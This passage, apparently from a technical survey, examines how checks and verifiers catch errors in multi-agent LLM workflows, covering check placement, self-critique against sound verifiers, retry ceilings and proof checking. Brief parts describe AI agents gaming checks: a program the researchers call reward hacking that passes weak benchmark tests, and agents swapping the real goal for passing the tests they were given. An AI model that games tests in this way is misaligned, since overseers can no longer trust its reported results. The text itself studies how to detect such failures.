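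The records of which agents changed their answers do not depend on such labels. When most of the agents started with the wrong answer, the group ended with the right one only about a third of the time. When a minority started with the right answer, it changed the outcome in about 30% of cases. About nine in ten correct majorities kept their answer to the end.

Repetition may explain part of this. In the model of error spread in *From Spark to Fire*, each colleague that already holds a false belief gives an agent another chance to adopt it. If each colleague has a 30% chance of persuading the agent, three acting independently have a 66% chance. A single dissenter has to counter them all with one message. Stronger models may not help. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached almost total consensus and corrected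 very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that capable models write more persuasive explanations, including for wrong answers.

Pitre and colleagues studied discussions mostly among open models, on tasks that do not fully represent teams building software through shared files and tools. But about 29% of the failed runs came from short programming tasks, some with separate agents to write, review and edit the code. In one of the two programming sets, 31.9% of the failed runs included a disagreement that the team never recovered from, compared with 18.3% elsewhere.

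A correct objection helps only if the team cannot finish until it has fixed the problem or shown that the objection is mistaken. In ChatDev's revised loop, for example, the CTO agent has to confirm that the team has dealt with the reviews. In an ordinary discussion, the other agents can read an objection, praise it and still leave it out of the final answer.

But the power to make binding decisions does not make up for a lack of evidence. Some of the teams had a supervisor that questioned the agents, guided the discussion and made the final decision when necessary. These teams changed their answers back and forth less often, but they did not fail significantly less. A supervisor with no better information than the team can enforce a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Letting the agents look up source documents helped much more, reducing the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on the same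 questions, which required combining facts from several texts.

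## Checks placed between the steps of a workflow

Checks between steps can stop an error before other agents build on it, and they narrow the search for the step that went wrong. But checking every step takes a lot of resources, so a designer usually has to choose a few places to put checks.

Suppose an investor asks how much a retailer's existing shops increased their sales between 2023 and 2025. One agent retrieves the annual reports, a second extracts the two sales figures, a third calculates the growth, and a fourth writes the answer. The budget allows two checks by a model.

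### Choosing which steps to check

Sherlock, the system built by Ro and colleagues, deliberately introduces errors into a workflow to estimate how much damage an error in each step can do. It runs the workflow normally, then corrupts one step, reruns everything after it, and measures how much the accuracy of the final result drops. It can corrupt a step by altering its instruction, removing information from earlier steps, or replacing its output with a faulty one. Ro and colleagues mixed these faults in roughly the proportions that Cemri and colleagues had found in real teams of agents.

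Over more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, errors in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step were the next most harmful, since a misreading there can affect every later step. Errors in the middle steps did the least harm, although steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable than the others. Sherlock therefore checks the last step first, then the first step, then the middle steps with the most inputs. With the same number of checks, this order gave more accurate results than random or evenly spaced placement.

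For the investor's question, Sherlock would check the written answer and the retrieval. But its rule is based only on how much harm an error does, not on how often each step goes wrong or how likely a checker is to notice. The figures below are invented, and are based on the assumption that redoing a rejected step fixes it.

| Step | Chance of an error | Errors that spoil the answer | Errors the check catches | Wrong answers prevented per 1,000 tasks |
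|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 2% | 80% | 60% | 9.6 |
| Extract | 8% | 60% | 70% | 33.6 |
| Calculate | 3% | 60% | 95% | 17.1 |
| Report | 2% | 100% | 50% | 10.0 |

Sherlock's two checks would prevent about 20 wrong answers, while checks on extraction and calculation would prevent about 51. The table counts only errors made in the step itself. A checker that compared the written answer with the annual reports would also catch some earlier errors, so the last check could prevent more wrong answers than the table shows. Sherlock's rule makes most sense when nobody has measured the steps, for example because a model has just generated the workflow. Ro and colleagues designed it for that situation.

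A theoretical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) makes the opposite simplification and treats all errors as equally harmful, because a task succeeds only if every step does. Checks should then go where errors are most frequent. Anchan and Sen assume that an agent becomes less reliable as its context grows. In an illustrative example, an agent reconciling a ledger fails on about 1% of transactions at the start, 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th. Under this assumption, checks work best late in an agent's run, just before it hands over its work.

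### Why a handoff may be a good place

Anchan and Sen also give a reason to prefer handoffs that has nothing to do with how often the agent errs. Let *q* be the share of errors that a checker would catch if its own mistakes were unrelated to the working agent's. Let *ρ* be the probability that the two share the cause of a failure, for example because both misread the same footnote. The effective catch rate is then

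*q*(1 − *ρ*)

A checker with a *q* of 80% catches 72% of errors if *ρ* is 10%, but only 40% if *ρ* is 50%. Suppose a step fails 5% of the time and the agent gets one retry after a rejection, with the same chance of failure as the first attempt. The failure rate then falls to about 1.6% if *ρ* is 10% and 3.1% if *ρ* is 50%.

Their proposition compares a new checker at a handoff with an agent that checks itself in the middle of its run. If *ρ* is smaller at the handoff, the formula implies that the same check removes more errors there. Anchan and Sen call the premise that *ρ* is smaller "plausible and not established". To support it, they cite research in which models that reconsidered the same evidence in the same conversation tended to repeat their errors. They propose testing it by giving one checker the same instructions in both positions, on the same pieces of work. Their own experiment,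 on ledgers, did not test this premise; it tested when dividing work between agents is worthwhile.

The model also leaves out false rejections, where a checker stops sound work. It doesn't support adding handoffs just to create places for checks. At a handoff, the next agent receives a summary that may omit something it needs, and the resulting errors can outweigh those the check catches. The check and any retry also use computation that the working agent could have used to think longer.

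### Checks written with the plan

A checker between two steps needs to know what the later step requires. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planner, the agent that divides up the task, specifies these requirements. Before any work starts, it writes the instructions and checks for each subtask. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are plain-language criteria for a model to judge.

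For the extraction step, the planner might require two values named `sales_2023` and `sales_2025`. A Python check could confirm that both are positive numbers in the same unit, and a plain-language check could assess whether each figure comes from the column for the right year. The work must pass every check. If it fails one, the agent receives the reason and tries again, for up to three attempts. If every attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work restarts from the beginning, with a limit of five rounds.

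One of the test problems shows what such a check can add. It asks whether some real number *x* is never a solution of this equation, whatever the value of *a*:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

The agents solved the equation for *a*, which gave a fraction whose denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2. They concluded that neither number could be a solution. But the numerator is also zero at −2. Substituting −2 into the original equation gives 0 = 0, which is true for every *a*, so −2 is always a solution. Substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, which is never true, so 2 is never a solution and is the only correct answer.

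In a comparison system, a general-purpose checker that worked from the previous step's output accepted the incorrect answer −2. VeriMAP's planner passed the original equation to the last step and attached a Python check of the algebra. The check rejected −2, and the agent corrected its answer on the next attempt. The equation was as important as the code, because the check could not have tested the answer without it.

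Xu and colleagues report gains over the next-best system, a single agent with tools, of up to 4.05 percentage points on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, and 9.8 points on Olympiads, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table gives the share of tasks solved. The named model plans for the two teams and does all the work in the single-agent column. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, carries out the teams' subtasks.

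| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Team with general-purpose checker | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-4.1 | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Olympiads, GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |
| Olympiads, o3 | 58.6% | 56.9% | 68.4% |
| MultiHopRAG, GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| MultiHopRAG, o3 | 31.8% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| MultiHopRAG, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% | 79.0% | 64.6% |

The 9.8-point gain depends on using o3 as the planner. With GPT-4.1, the gain on the same problems was 0.4 points. The gain on BigCodeBench-Hard is three more tasks solved out of 74.

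The last two rows show the danger of relying on the planner. MultiHopRAG questions require facts from several news articles, and the checks for them are almost all in plain language. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 14 points lower than the team with the general-purpose checker and 20 points lower than the single agent. Xu and colleagues suggest that if a model can already answer such questions well, writing a good plan may be harder than answering them.

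A check that is too strict rejects sound work on all three attempts, and the team then discards a good plan, while one that is too loose marks errors as approved. The same planner writes both the instruction and the check, so if it misunderstands the task, an agent that follows the wrong instruction will pass.

Both kinds of error were common on BigCodeBench-Hard. The general-purpose checker accepted wrong results on 71.6% of the tasks. Its team solved only 28.4%, so it apparently accepted every wrong program. VeriMAP reduced wrong acceptances to 23.0% of the tasks, but rejected correct programs on another 21.6%. If these shares count final programs, as the totals suggest, VeriMAP accepted 31 programs, of which 17 (55%) were wrong, only slightly below the 59% error rate for all its programs.

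So VeriMAP's verdict on a finished program was nearly useless, but its checks still improved the results by prompting further attempts. Without replanning, VeriMAP solved only 31.1% of the tasks, fewer than the single agent. The general-purpose checker gained nothing from replanning because it almost never rejected anything.

### Choosing a checker and running ahead of it

VeriMAP's extra checks and retries added only about a tenth of a cent per task, but other methods can cost many times as much as the step they check. Ro and colleagues found that the more expensive ones were not always more accurate, and that some made the results worse. Sherlock therefore chooses a checker for each step by its expected value:

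accuracy gain − *λ* × cost

Here *λ* expresses how much cost the user will accept for more accuracy. Suppose one checker adds 6 points of accuracy at a cost of 2 units and another adds 8 points at a cost of 10. If a unit of cost is worth half a point, the first scores 5 and the second 3, so Sherlock would use the first. A small trained model predicts the best checker from the text of the subtask.

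Sherlock's checkers return a revised output as well as a judgement. The revisions are often small, so Sherlock starts the next step before the check finishes. For example, a calculation can start while a checker is still reviewing the figures extracted for it. If the review leaves the figures essentially unchanged, Sherlock keeps the result. Otherwise, it discards the result and reruns the calculation with the corrected figures.

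It is hard to decide when a revision matters. For tasks that produce ordinary text or use tools, Sherlock measures how much the wording of the two versions overlaps, which takes under 0.05 seconds. For mathematics and code, this measure was no better than guessing. A report that gives sales of $9.1 billion instead of $1.9 billion has almost the same wording, but the wrong figure makes the calculation useless. Sherlock therefore reruns the later steps after any revision to mathematics or code.

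On average, Sherlock was 18.3% more accurate than the same workflows without checks. Running ahead reduced the average time to a fully checked answer by between 21.9% and 48.7%, depending on the benchmark, compared with waiting for each check. This doesn't mean that a checked workflow is faster than an unchecked one. The checks cost 26.0% less than those selected by a rival method that searches through many possible workflows.

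The working agent in these tests was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, while one of the available checkers used a model with 70 billion parameters. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from a stronger model revising the work, and a team that already uses a strong model might gain less.

Running checks in parallel with the work suits only steps that can be undone. Sherlock can discard a calculation, but the workflow has to wait for the check's result before emailing the investor.

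### Verdicts that a program enforces

In Afoud and Wu's VReAct design, ordinary code moves the work from one step to the next, and no agent can continue past a rejection. Each check belongs to one level of the specification: a single step, the plan that combines the steps, or the user's request. A rejection sends the work back to the level that failed. If a step retrieves the wrong annual report, the system repeats the retrieval. If the steps don't fit together, the system revises the plan and redoes only the work that depends on the revised part.

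The pilot study included the checks on steps and on final answers, but not the check on how the steps fit together. Without a planner, the checked agent answered eight of ten questions and declined the other two, while the plain agent answered none. The ten questions were five questions asked twice, and the checked agent behaved identically both times.

The plain agent failed because it kept calling tools until it hit a limit, not because it gave wrong answers. The checked version also had a safeguard that blocked repeated tool calls, and this alone might have prevented the failure. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the checks, so the pilot is weak evidence for either.

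*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to compute the verdict as well as enforce it. It also addresses a weakness of checkers that read transcripts. A transcript records what an agent did and what its tools returned, but not necessarily the final state of the agent's work. For example, the extraction agent might print the correct sales figures, save them to a file, and later accidentally overwrite the file while reformatting it. The transcript would contain the correct figures, but the calculation agent would read the wrong ones. A checker couldn't detect the error, however carefully it read the transcript, if nothing there showed the file's final contents.

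Agent-as-a-Verifier distinguishes evidence from the transcript from evidence gathered by inspecting or testing the finished work. Transcript evidence can neither confirm nor refute a requirement about the finished work.

One model lists the claims the result depends on. Another derives the requirements from the task and a description of the starting state, without seeing the agent's account of its work. This prevents the agent from replacing the real goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given. A third model looks for missing or excessive requirements. Other models propose the checks, run them and review the evidence.

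A program, not a model, combines the outcomes of the checks and marks the result as verified only if conclusive evidence shows that every requirement holds. A check that crashes or cannot run never counts as a success.

Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose among five finished attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. In the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, the system chose correctly 30 times, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model scored transcripts. That method gave 77% of the attempts a score between 0.45 and 0.55, so its choices often depended on tiny differences. However, the researchers counted a choice as correct if any of the attempts tied for first place was correct. This favours a system that sorts attempts into a few grades, because such a system produces more ties.

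The evidence still fell short in the six wrong choices. In two tasks, the checks relied on files that the agent itself had changed. In two others, the system read a requirement too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check, in one case because an image-processing model was unavailable.

They then let a working agent use the system during its task. On two of the benchmarks, the agent got up to three chances to continue if it tried to stop without a passing verdict.

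| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the checker | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Each version attempted each task only once. Across the three benchmarks, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the checker and 9 only without it. The combined result is unlikely to be luck, though none of the three differences is conclusive on its own. A greater limitation is that the checked runs took about ten times as long, and the study didn't give the plain agent the same amount of computation. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the checker's verdicts.

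In one case the checker found an error that the benchmark's own tests had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and the corresponding eigenvector, and the result had to satisfy a stated equation. After testing 4,083 matrices, the checker found one for which the equation failed, while the benchmark had tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking, meaning that it exploits a weakness in the test. But the failing matrix combined numbers around 10²³ with numbers below 1, so an ordinary rounding bug explains the failure just as well.

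### When every step passes and the whole fails

Even good evidence about each step may not show whether the steps together achieve what the user wanted. In an example from Afoud and Wu's pilot, the agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the eastern coast of a continent for England. To identify the continent, the agent had to find where a man called Ignacio Esparza was born.

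The agent correctly found that he was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The next step was supposed to find a navigator connected with that region but returned the wrong man. The third step looked for an explorer of "the region" in the previous result, although that result was a person, and returned James Cook. Each answer passed its check because it was of the type its step required and appeared in a retrieved text. The fault was in the plan, and the missing check on how the steps fit together could have detected that the third step needed a place but received a person.

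This helps explain why adding a planner reduced the pilot's score from eight correct answers out of ten to just one. The planner created connections between steps, and nothing checked them. Dividing the work also left each step with less of the budget.

A designer can check some connections between steps before running the workflow. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes each step by what it needs and what it should produce. It then uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that earlier steps provide everything a later one needs. This can reveal, for example, that a calculation expects a value that no earlier step produces.

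Workflows that passed did 11.94% better on average than those that failed, across five models and two sets of tasks. Some of the difference may be because carelessly written workflows also have other faults. The proof assumes that each step works as described, so a workflow can pass and still go wrong if, for example, an extraction agent copies the wrong number.

A well-connected plan can also answer the wrong question. The investor asked about the retailer's existing shops. If the planner leaves out "existing shops", the team will retrieve the right reports, extract the right total sales, calculate the growth correctly and describe it accurately. All four steps will pass, but the answer will include sales from shops that opened after 2023. Similarly, the ChatDev team's chess game compiled, as its reviewer required, but broke the rules of chess.

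The final check therefore has to use the user's own request, not the planner's version of it. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) presents a travel planner in which each booking step has its own written condition and another condition covers the whole request. The whole-request condition is needed because a flight and a hotel can each be reasonable but together exceed the traveller's budget.

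For the investor's question, one of the two checks should therefore be on the final answer, and the checker should have the original question and the annual reports. The other should be on extraction, where the table shows the most errors. The calculation can be checked too, because a few lines of code can repeat the arithmetic with very little computation.

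## Planning puzzles: a model's own critique against a sound verifier

Most of the gates described so far rely on a model to judge work that it might have got wrong itself. The argument for doing so assumes that many answers are easier to check than to produce, and that this holds for language models too, so a model can recognise mistakes of a kind it also makes. It also assumes that once the model has caught a mistake, another attempt is likely to be better.

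Mathematics supports the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one, at least for programs. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network one of a fixed number of colours so that no two connected points match. Nobody knows a method that finds such a colouring quickly for every large network, but a program can check a proposed colouring in a single pass through the connections. For language models, researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" to describe how much better a model is at recognising a correct answer than at producing one.

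However, a task that takes a program fewer steps may not be easier for a language model. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue that the number of steps a program needs should hardly matter to a model that works by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles what it has seen before. They tested this on puzzles, where a short program can check every answer.

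### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 instances of each of four puzzles: graph colouring, Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, the player lists the moves a robot hand should make to rearrange stacks of blocks. Each move has preconditions. For example, the hand cannot lift a block that has another on top. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names, so a move called "succumb" might require a condition called "pain".

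In the self-critique version, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged it and explained any errors in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 rejected the answer, it tried again with all its earlier answers and critiques in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, the judge was a sound verifier, a program that never accepts an answer that breaks the puzzle's rules. For the two planning puzzles, this was VAL, which follows a plan's moves in order and checks each move's preconditions and the final goal.

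The program's feedback was either just "wrong" or a description of the first error. In the simplest version, GPT-4 got no feedback, only the original prompt again, until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table shows the share of puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Own critique | Program: "wrong" only | Program: first error | Bare retries, up to 15 | Bare retries, up to 25 |
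|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

GPT-4's own critique lowered its success on three of the four puzzles. With 100 instances of each puzzle, the drops from 5% to 3% and from 4% to 0% could be chance, but the drop from 16% to 2% is too large for that. The sound verifier raised success on all four, so GPT-4 could often produce a correct answer but failed to identify it as correct.

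Stechly and colleagues measured the critic's two error rates on a larger set of proposed answers:

| Puzzle | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

The Blocksworld rates are less certain than the others. The counts behind them imply that 82.4% of the critic's verdicts were right, but the stated accuracy is 71.8%.

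A critic with these error rates can make results worse. In graph colouring, GPT-4 got about 16 of 100 puzzles right at the first attempt, and the critic would reject about 15 of those. GPT-4 then had to replace a correct colouring with a new one, which was usually wrong. When the rounds ran out, the latest attempt counted as the answer, even if an earlier one had been correct. The critic also accepted 6.5% of the wrong colourings and 4.2% of the correct ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that a colouring was correct.

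Game of 24 shows the opposite danger, that the critic will accept a wrong answer. It accepted only 10.4% of wrong answers, but if the rounds were independent, it would have an 81% chance of accepting at least one in a run of 15.

Mystery Blocksworld is the most direct test of whether checking a plan is easier than producing one for models, as it is for programs. It differs from ordinary Blocksworld only in its names, so a program can check its plans just as easily. Yet GPT-4 rejected 97.1% of correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld, compared with 15.5% in the ordinary version. Its ability to check plans depended much more on familiar wording than on the logical difficulty of the task.

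### Why detailed feedback added little

In three of the puzzles, describing the first error in the model's last answer made almost no difference compared with saying only that the answer was wrong. Listing every error did no better, scoring 34% in graph colouring and 6% in Mystery Blocksworld. Retrying with no feedback and no memory of earlier attempts achieved about as much.

The verifier therefore helped mainly by detecting a correct answer and ending the retries. Stechly and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 served mostly as a source of ideas. Bare retries also cost less because the prompt does not grow with each failure, and the savings can pay for more attempts.

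Blocksworld is an exception, which they discuss only briefly. Describing the first error raised success there from 60% to 87%, far too large a difference to be chance, possibly because an error in Blocksworld often suggests how to fix it. If the hand cannot lift a block because another is on top, the plan needs to move the top block first. In graph colouring, by contrast, changing the colour of one point to satisfy one connection may break another. Such feedback is useful only if it is true, and GPT-4's own critiques often were not. In graph colouring, GPT-4 cited connections that did not exist, and in Game of 24 it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

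*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar decline on school mathematics. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of reviewing its own answers. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some had used the known correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right. Another study's gain came from a review prompt with instructions that the original prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

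### What newer tests have changed

These results come from 2023 models, and later work has overturned part of them. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised the success of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on small Blocksworld puzzles from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside verifier. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%.

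The critique prompt listed the preconditions and effects of every action. It told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, checking the preconditions and writing down the resulting state. This is essentially VAL's procedure, carried out in words. The model did not have to judge the plan by an overall impression, which could mislead it when an invalid plan looked familiar. With a vote across five separate critiques of each plan, the model did nearly as well as it did with feedback from VAL itself.

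The contradiction with the earlier work is smaller than it looks, because Blocksworld was the one puzzle where GPT-4's self-critique had helped. But Bohnet and colleagues also found gains elsewhere, such as from 18.9% to 32.8% on a difficult task of planning deliveries between cities. They describe their results on a version of Blocksworld with non-specific names as impressive. The method did not improve the Blocksworld results of Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model.

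Another possibility is that models can recognise their errors but don't look for them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one version the error appeared in the user's message, and in the other it appeared in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

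For example, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error was the user's, but in only 28% when the error was its own, would have a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Since the errors were identical in both cases, the models must have had the knowledge to correct them.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary training datasets he examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In one dataset written by a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contained 170 such words. Further training on just 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

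Planted errors may make a checker look better than it is, though. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them to the same models as the user's errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they did not know better. A checking agent has to catch natural errors, so this lower range is more relevant to a gate than the 64.5%.

Training can also improve checking directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate judges of their own solutions after training on that task, and could also judge other models' solutions. It is therefore no longer safe to generalise the old finding that models cannot check themselves. However, wrongly rejecting correct work can still hurt performance. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), a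 very small model trained on multiplication did badly when its self-check had a high false-negative rate, much as GPT-4 did in graph colouring.

### How much checking adds, and on which tasks

A checker's accuracy does not show how much it helps, since accepting everything from an agent that is right 95% of the time is 95% accurate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore define a checker's gain as

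gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

For the online shop's checker, the gain is 3.9 percentage points (98.9% minus 95%). The gain calculated from GPT-4's error rates is about −5 points in graph colouring and about +35 points in Blocksworld.

The actual improvement in Blocksworld was only 15 points. The formula applies when a model can make unlimited fresh attempts, each with the same chance of success. GPT-4 had at most 15 rounds, its prompts included its own mistaken critiques, and the puzzles it had not yet solved were probably the harder ones. In experiments by Lu and colleagues with 144 pairs of models, the formula predicted the actual improvement better when the solver had ten attempts than when it had three.

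They also compared nine kinds of task. Checking produced larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems, which were easy to check relative to how hard they were to solve, than on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. A checker can test a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, but to judge a claim about a chemical reaction it generally needs the same knowledge as the model that made the claim.

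Matrix multiplication (multiplying grids of numbers) was also hard to check. Multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers exposes almost any error with much less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication. Lu and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that checking a product offers no shortcut, but few models would use this one without a prompt. As with Blocksworld, the advantage of checking over solving depends on the procedure the checker follows.

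Models tended to be good at checking the tasks they were also good at solving. This makes it less likely that a checker will help most where the working agent is weakest.

### The ceiling on retries

If the verifier is sound, retrying after a rejection can only help. With a fallible checker, retries also let wrong answers through, which limits how much retrying can achieve on hard problems.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this in programming. It used a benchmark's standard tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to establish whether a program was correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also turned every number into a whole number, so 2.5 became 2. The standard tests accepted it because they used only whole numbers.

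To explain the results, they built a simple mathematical model with two kinds of problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, they estimated that an attempt succeeds 87% of the time on an easy problem and 13% on a hard one. The checker accepts every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. The table shows at which attempt the checker first accepts a program when Llama keeps retrying, in 1,000 runs on one easy problem and 1,000 on one hard problem.

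| Attempt | Easy: correct answer accepted | Easy: wrong answer accepted | Hard: correct answer accepted | Hard: wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 870 | 33 | 130 | 218 |
| Second | 85 | 3 | 85 | 142 |
| Third | 8 | 0 | 55 | 93 |
| All later attempts | 1 | 0 | 104 | 174 |

With retries, 96% of runs on the easy problem end with a correct answer, but only 37% of runs on the hard problem do. Each attempt at the hard problem has a 13% chance of producing a correct answer, which the checker accepts. The other 87% of attempts produce wrong answers, and the checker accepts a quarter of these, or about 22% of all attempts. The ratio of correct to wrong accepted answers is therefore 13 to 22 on every attempt. More attempts leave fewer runs without an answer but don't change this ratio, so no more than 37% of runs can end with a correct answer.

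If a sound verifier removed the wrong acceptances, the model would solve the hard problem in 88% of runs within 15 attempts, and eventually in all of them. This fits the GPT-4 experiment, where allowing 25 bare retries instead of 15 raised the success rate on every puzzle.

In practice, a developer doesn't know which problems are hard. The first attempt across both problems gives 1,000 correct answers and about 250 wrong ones, which may well be worthwhile. The second adds 170 correct and 145 wrong, and the third adds about 63 correct and 93 wrong. Nearly all the easy runs have finished by then, so further attempts go to the hard problem, where the checker accepts more wrong answers than correct ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, even the first attempt does about as much harm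 as good.

The benchmark results were similar. When a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted, even though they treated computation as free. When errors were assumed to do less harm, the best limit varied considerably between models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for this.

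The ceiling also limits how far a cheap model can replace an expensive one. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but were wrong. For some of them, the share of correct programs among those that passed was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries would have let them match it. These models are now old, but the same limit applies to any model whose checker accepts some wrong answers.

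A rejection is therefore also evidence that the problem is hard. In the example, a run has an 87% chance of being on the hard problem after one failure and a 98% chance after two. This is another reason to escalate after a few rejections instead of raising the retry limit.

Stroebl and colleagues regard false rejections as less serious because another attempt can produce another correct answer. They acknowledge that a checker might reject every correct solution to a problem, but are unsure whether this happens in practice. The checking programs in *VerifierBench* have since shown that it does.

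### LLM-Modulo and its missing requirements

If models are good at proposing answers and programs are good at checking them, a system can divide the work that way. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes such a design, which Stechly and colleagues recommend based on their own results. The language model suggests a plan, and external critics each check it against the criteria they can test. The plan passes only if every critic accepts it; otherwise, the model tries again.

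For a weekend trip, one critic could check that the total price is within the budget, another that each train leaves after the previous one arrives, and a third that the museum is open on the chosen day. Each critic is a short program that only has to check its own part of the plan.

An extra critic can only remove plans, so false rejections add up if the critics are fallible. Ten critics that each independently reject 2% of good plans would together reject 18% of them.

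The critics' greater limitation is that they can only test written requirements. Suppose the traveller's mother cannot climb stairs, but nobody has entered this as a requirement. A fourth-floor hotel room in a building without a lift would still pass the checks on budget, timetable and opening hours. The critics are sound for the written requirements, but their false acceptance rate for this unwritten one is 100%. Retrying doesn't help, because if only 30% of the plans that meet the written requirements would suit the mother, only about 30% of accepted plans will, however many the model proposes.

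The rules of a formal puzzle are the whole task, so a plan that passes a check against all of them is correct. Bohnet and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a perfect verifier for most planning tasks of interest. People usually describe a holiday or a meeting in ordinary language and leave much unsaid. Stroebl and colleagues likewise count critics that check a travel plan against predefined constraints as imperfect verifiers, along with unit tests and model judges.

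A model can help by writing the requirements, as in Agent-as-a-Verifier. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a missed requirement can still lead to a wrong verdict, and that their system does not provide an end-to-end proof because a model interprets the task. The model can then make its mistake when writing the requirements instead of when judging the plan. This can still be an improvement, because the traveller can read a short list of requirements before the search begins and notice that it doesn't mention stairs.

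## Proof-checking agents in mathematics

A short program can check every move in a Blocksworld plan but not most mathematical proofs, because mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A language model can read such a proof, but it has to judge every step before accepting it, because a single false step leaves the conclusion unproved.

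### Checking the answer and checking the steps

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. An outcome check compares only the final answer with the known one, so it accepts the pupil's work. A step check examines the method and rejects it, because crossing out the sixes in 26/63 would give 2/3, which is wrong.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that developers trained models for mathematics mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The models mastered contests with numerical answers, but still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Checking final answers also doesn't work for many theorems, because the problem states the conclusion and asks only for the argument. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained on human labels for each step was better at picking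 out correct solutions to competition problems than one trained on final answers.

Checking a proof step by step creates many more opportunities for false alarms. If a checker wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will object to at least one step in about 63% of sound 100-step proofs. A proof checker therefore has to avoid false alarms as well as find real flaws.

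### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the checking of checkers

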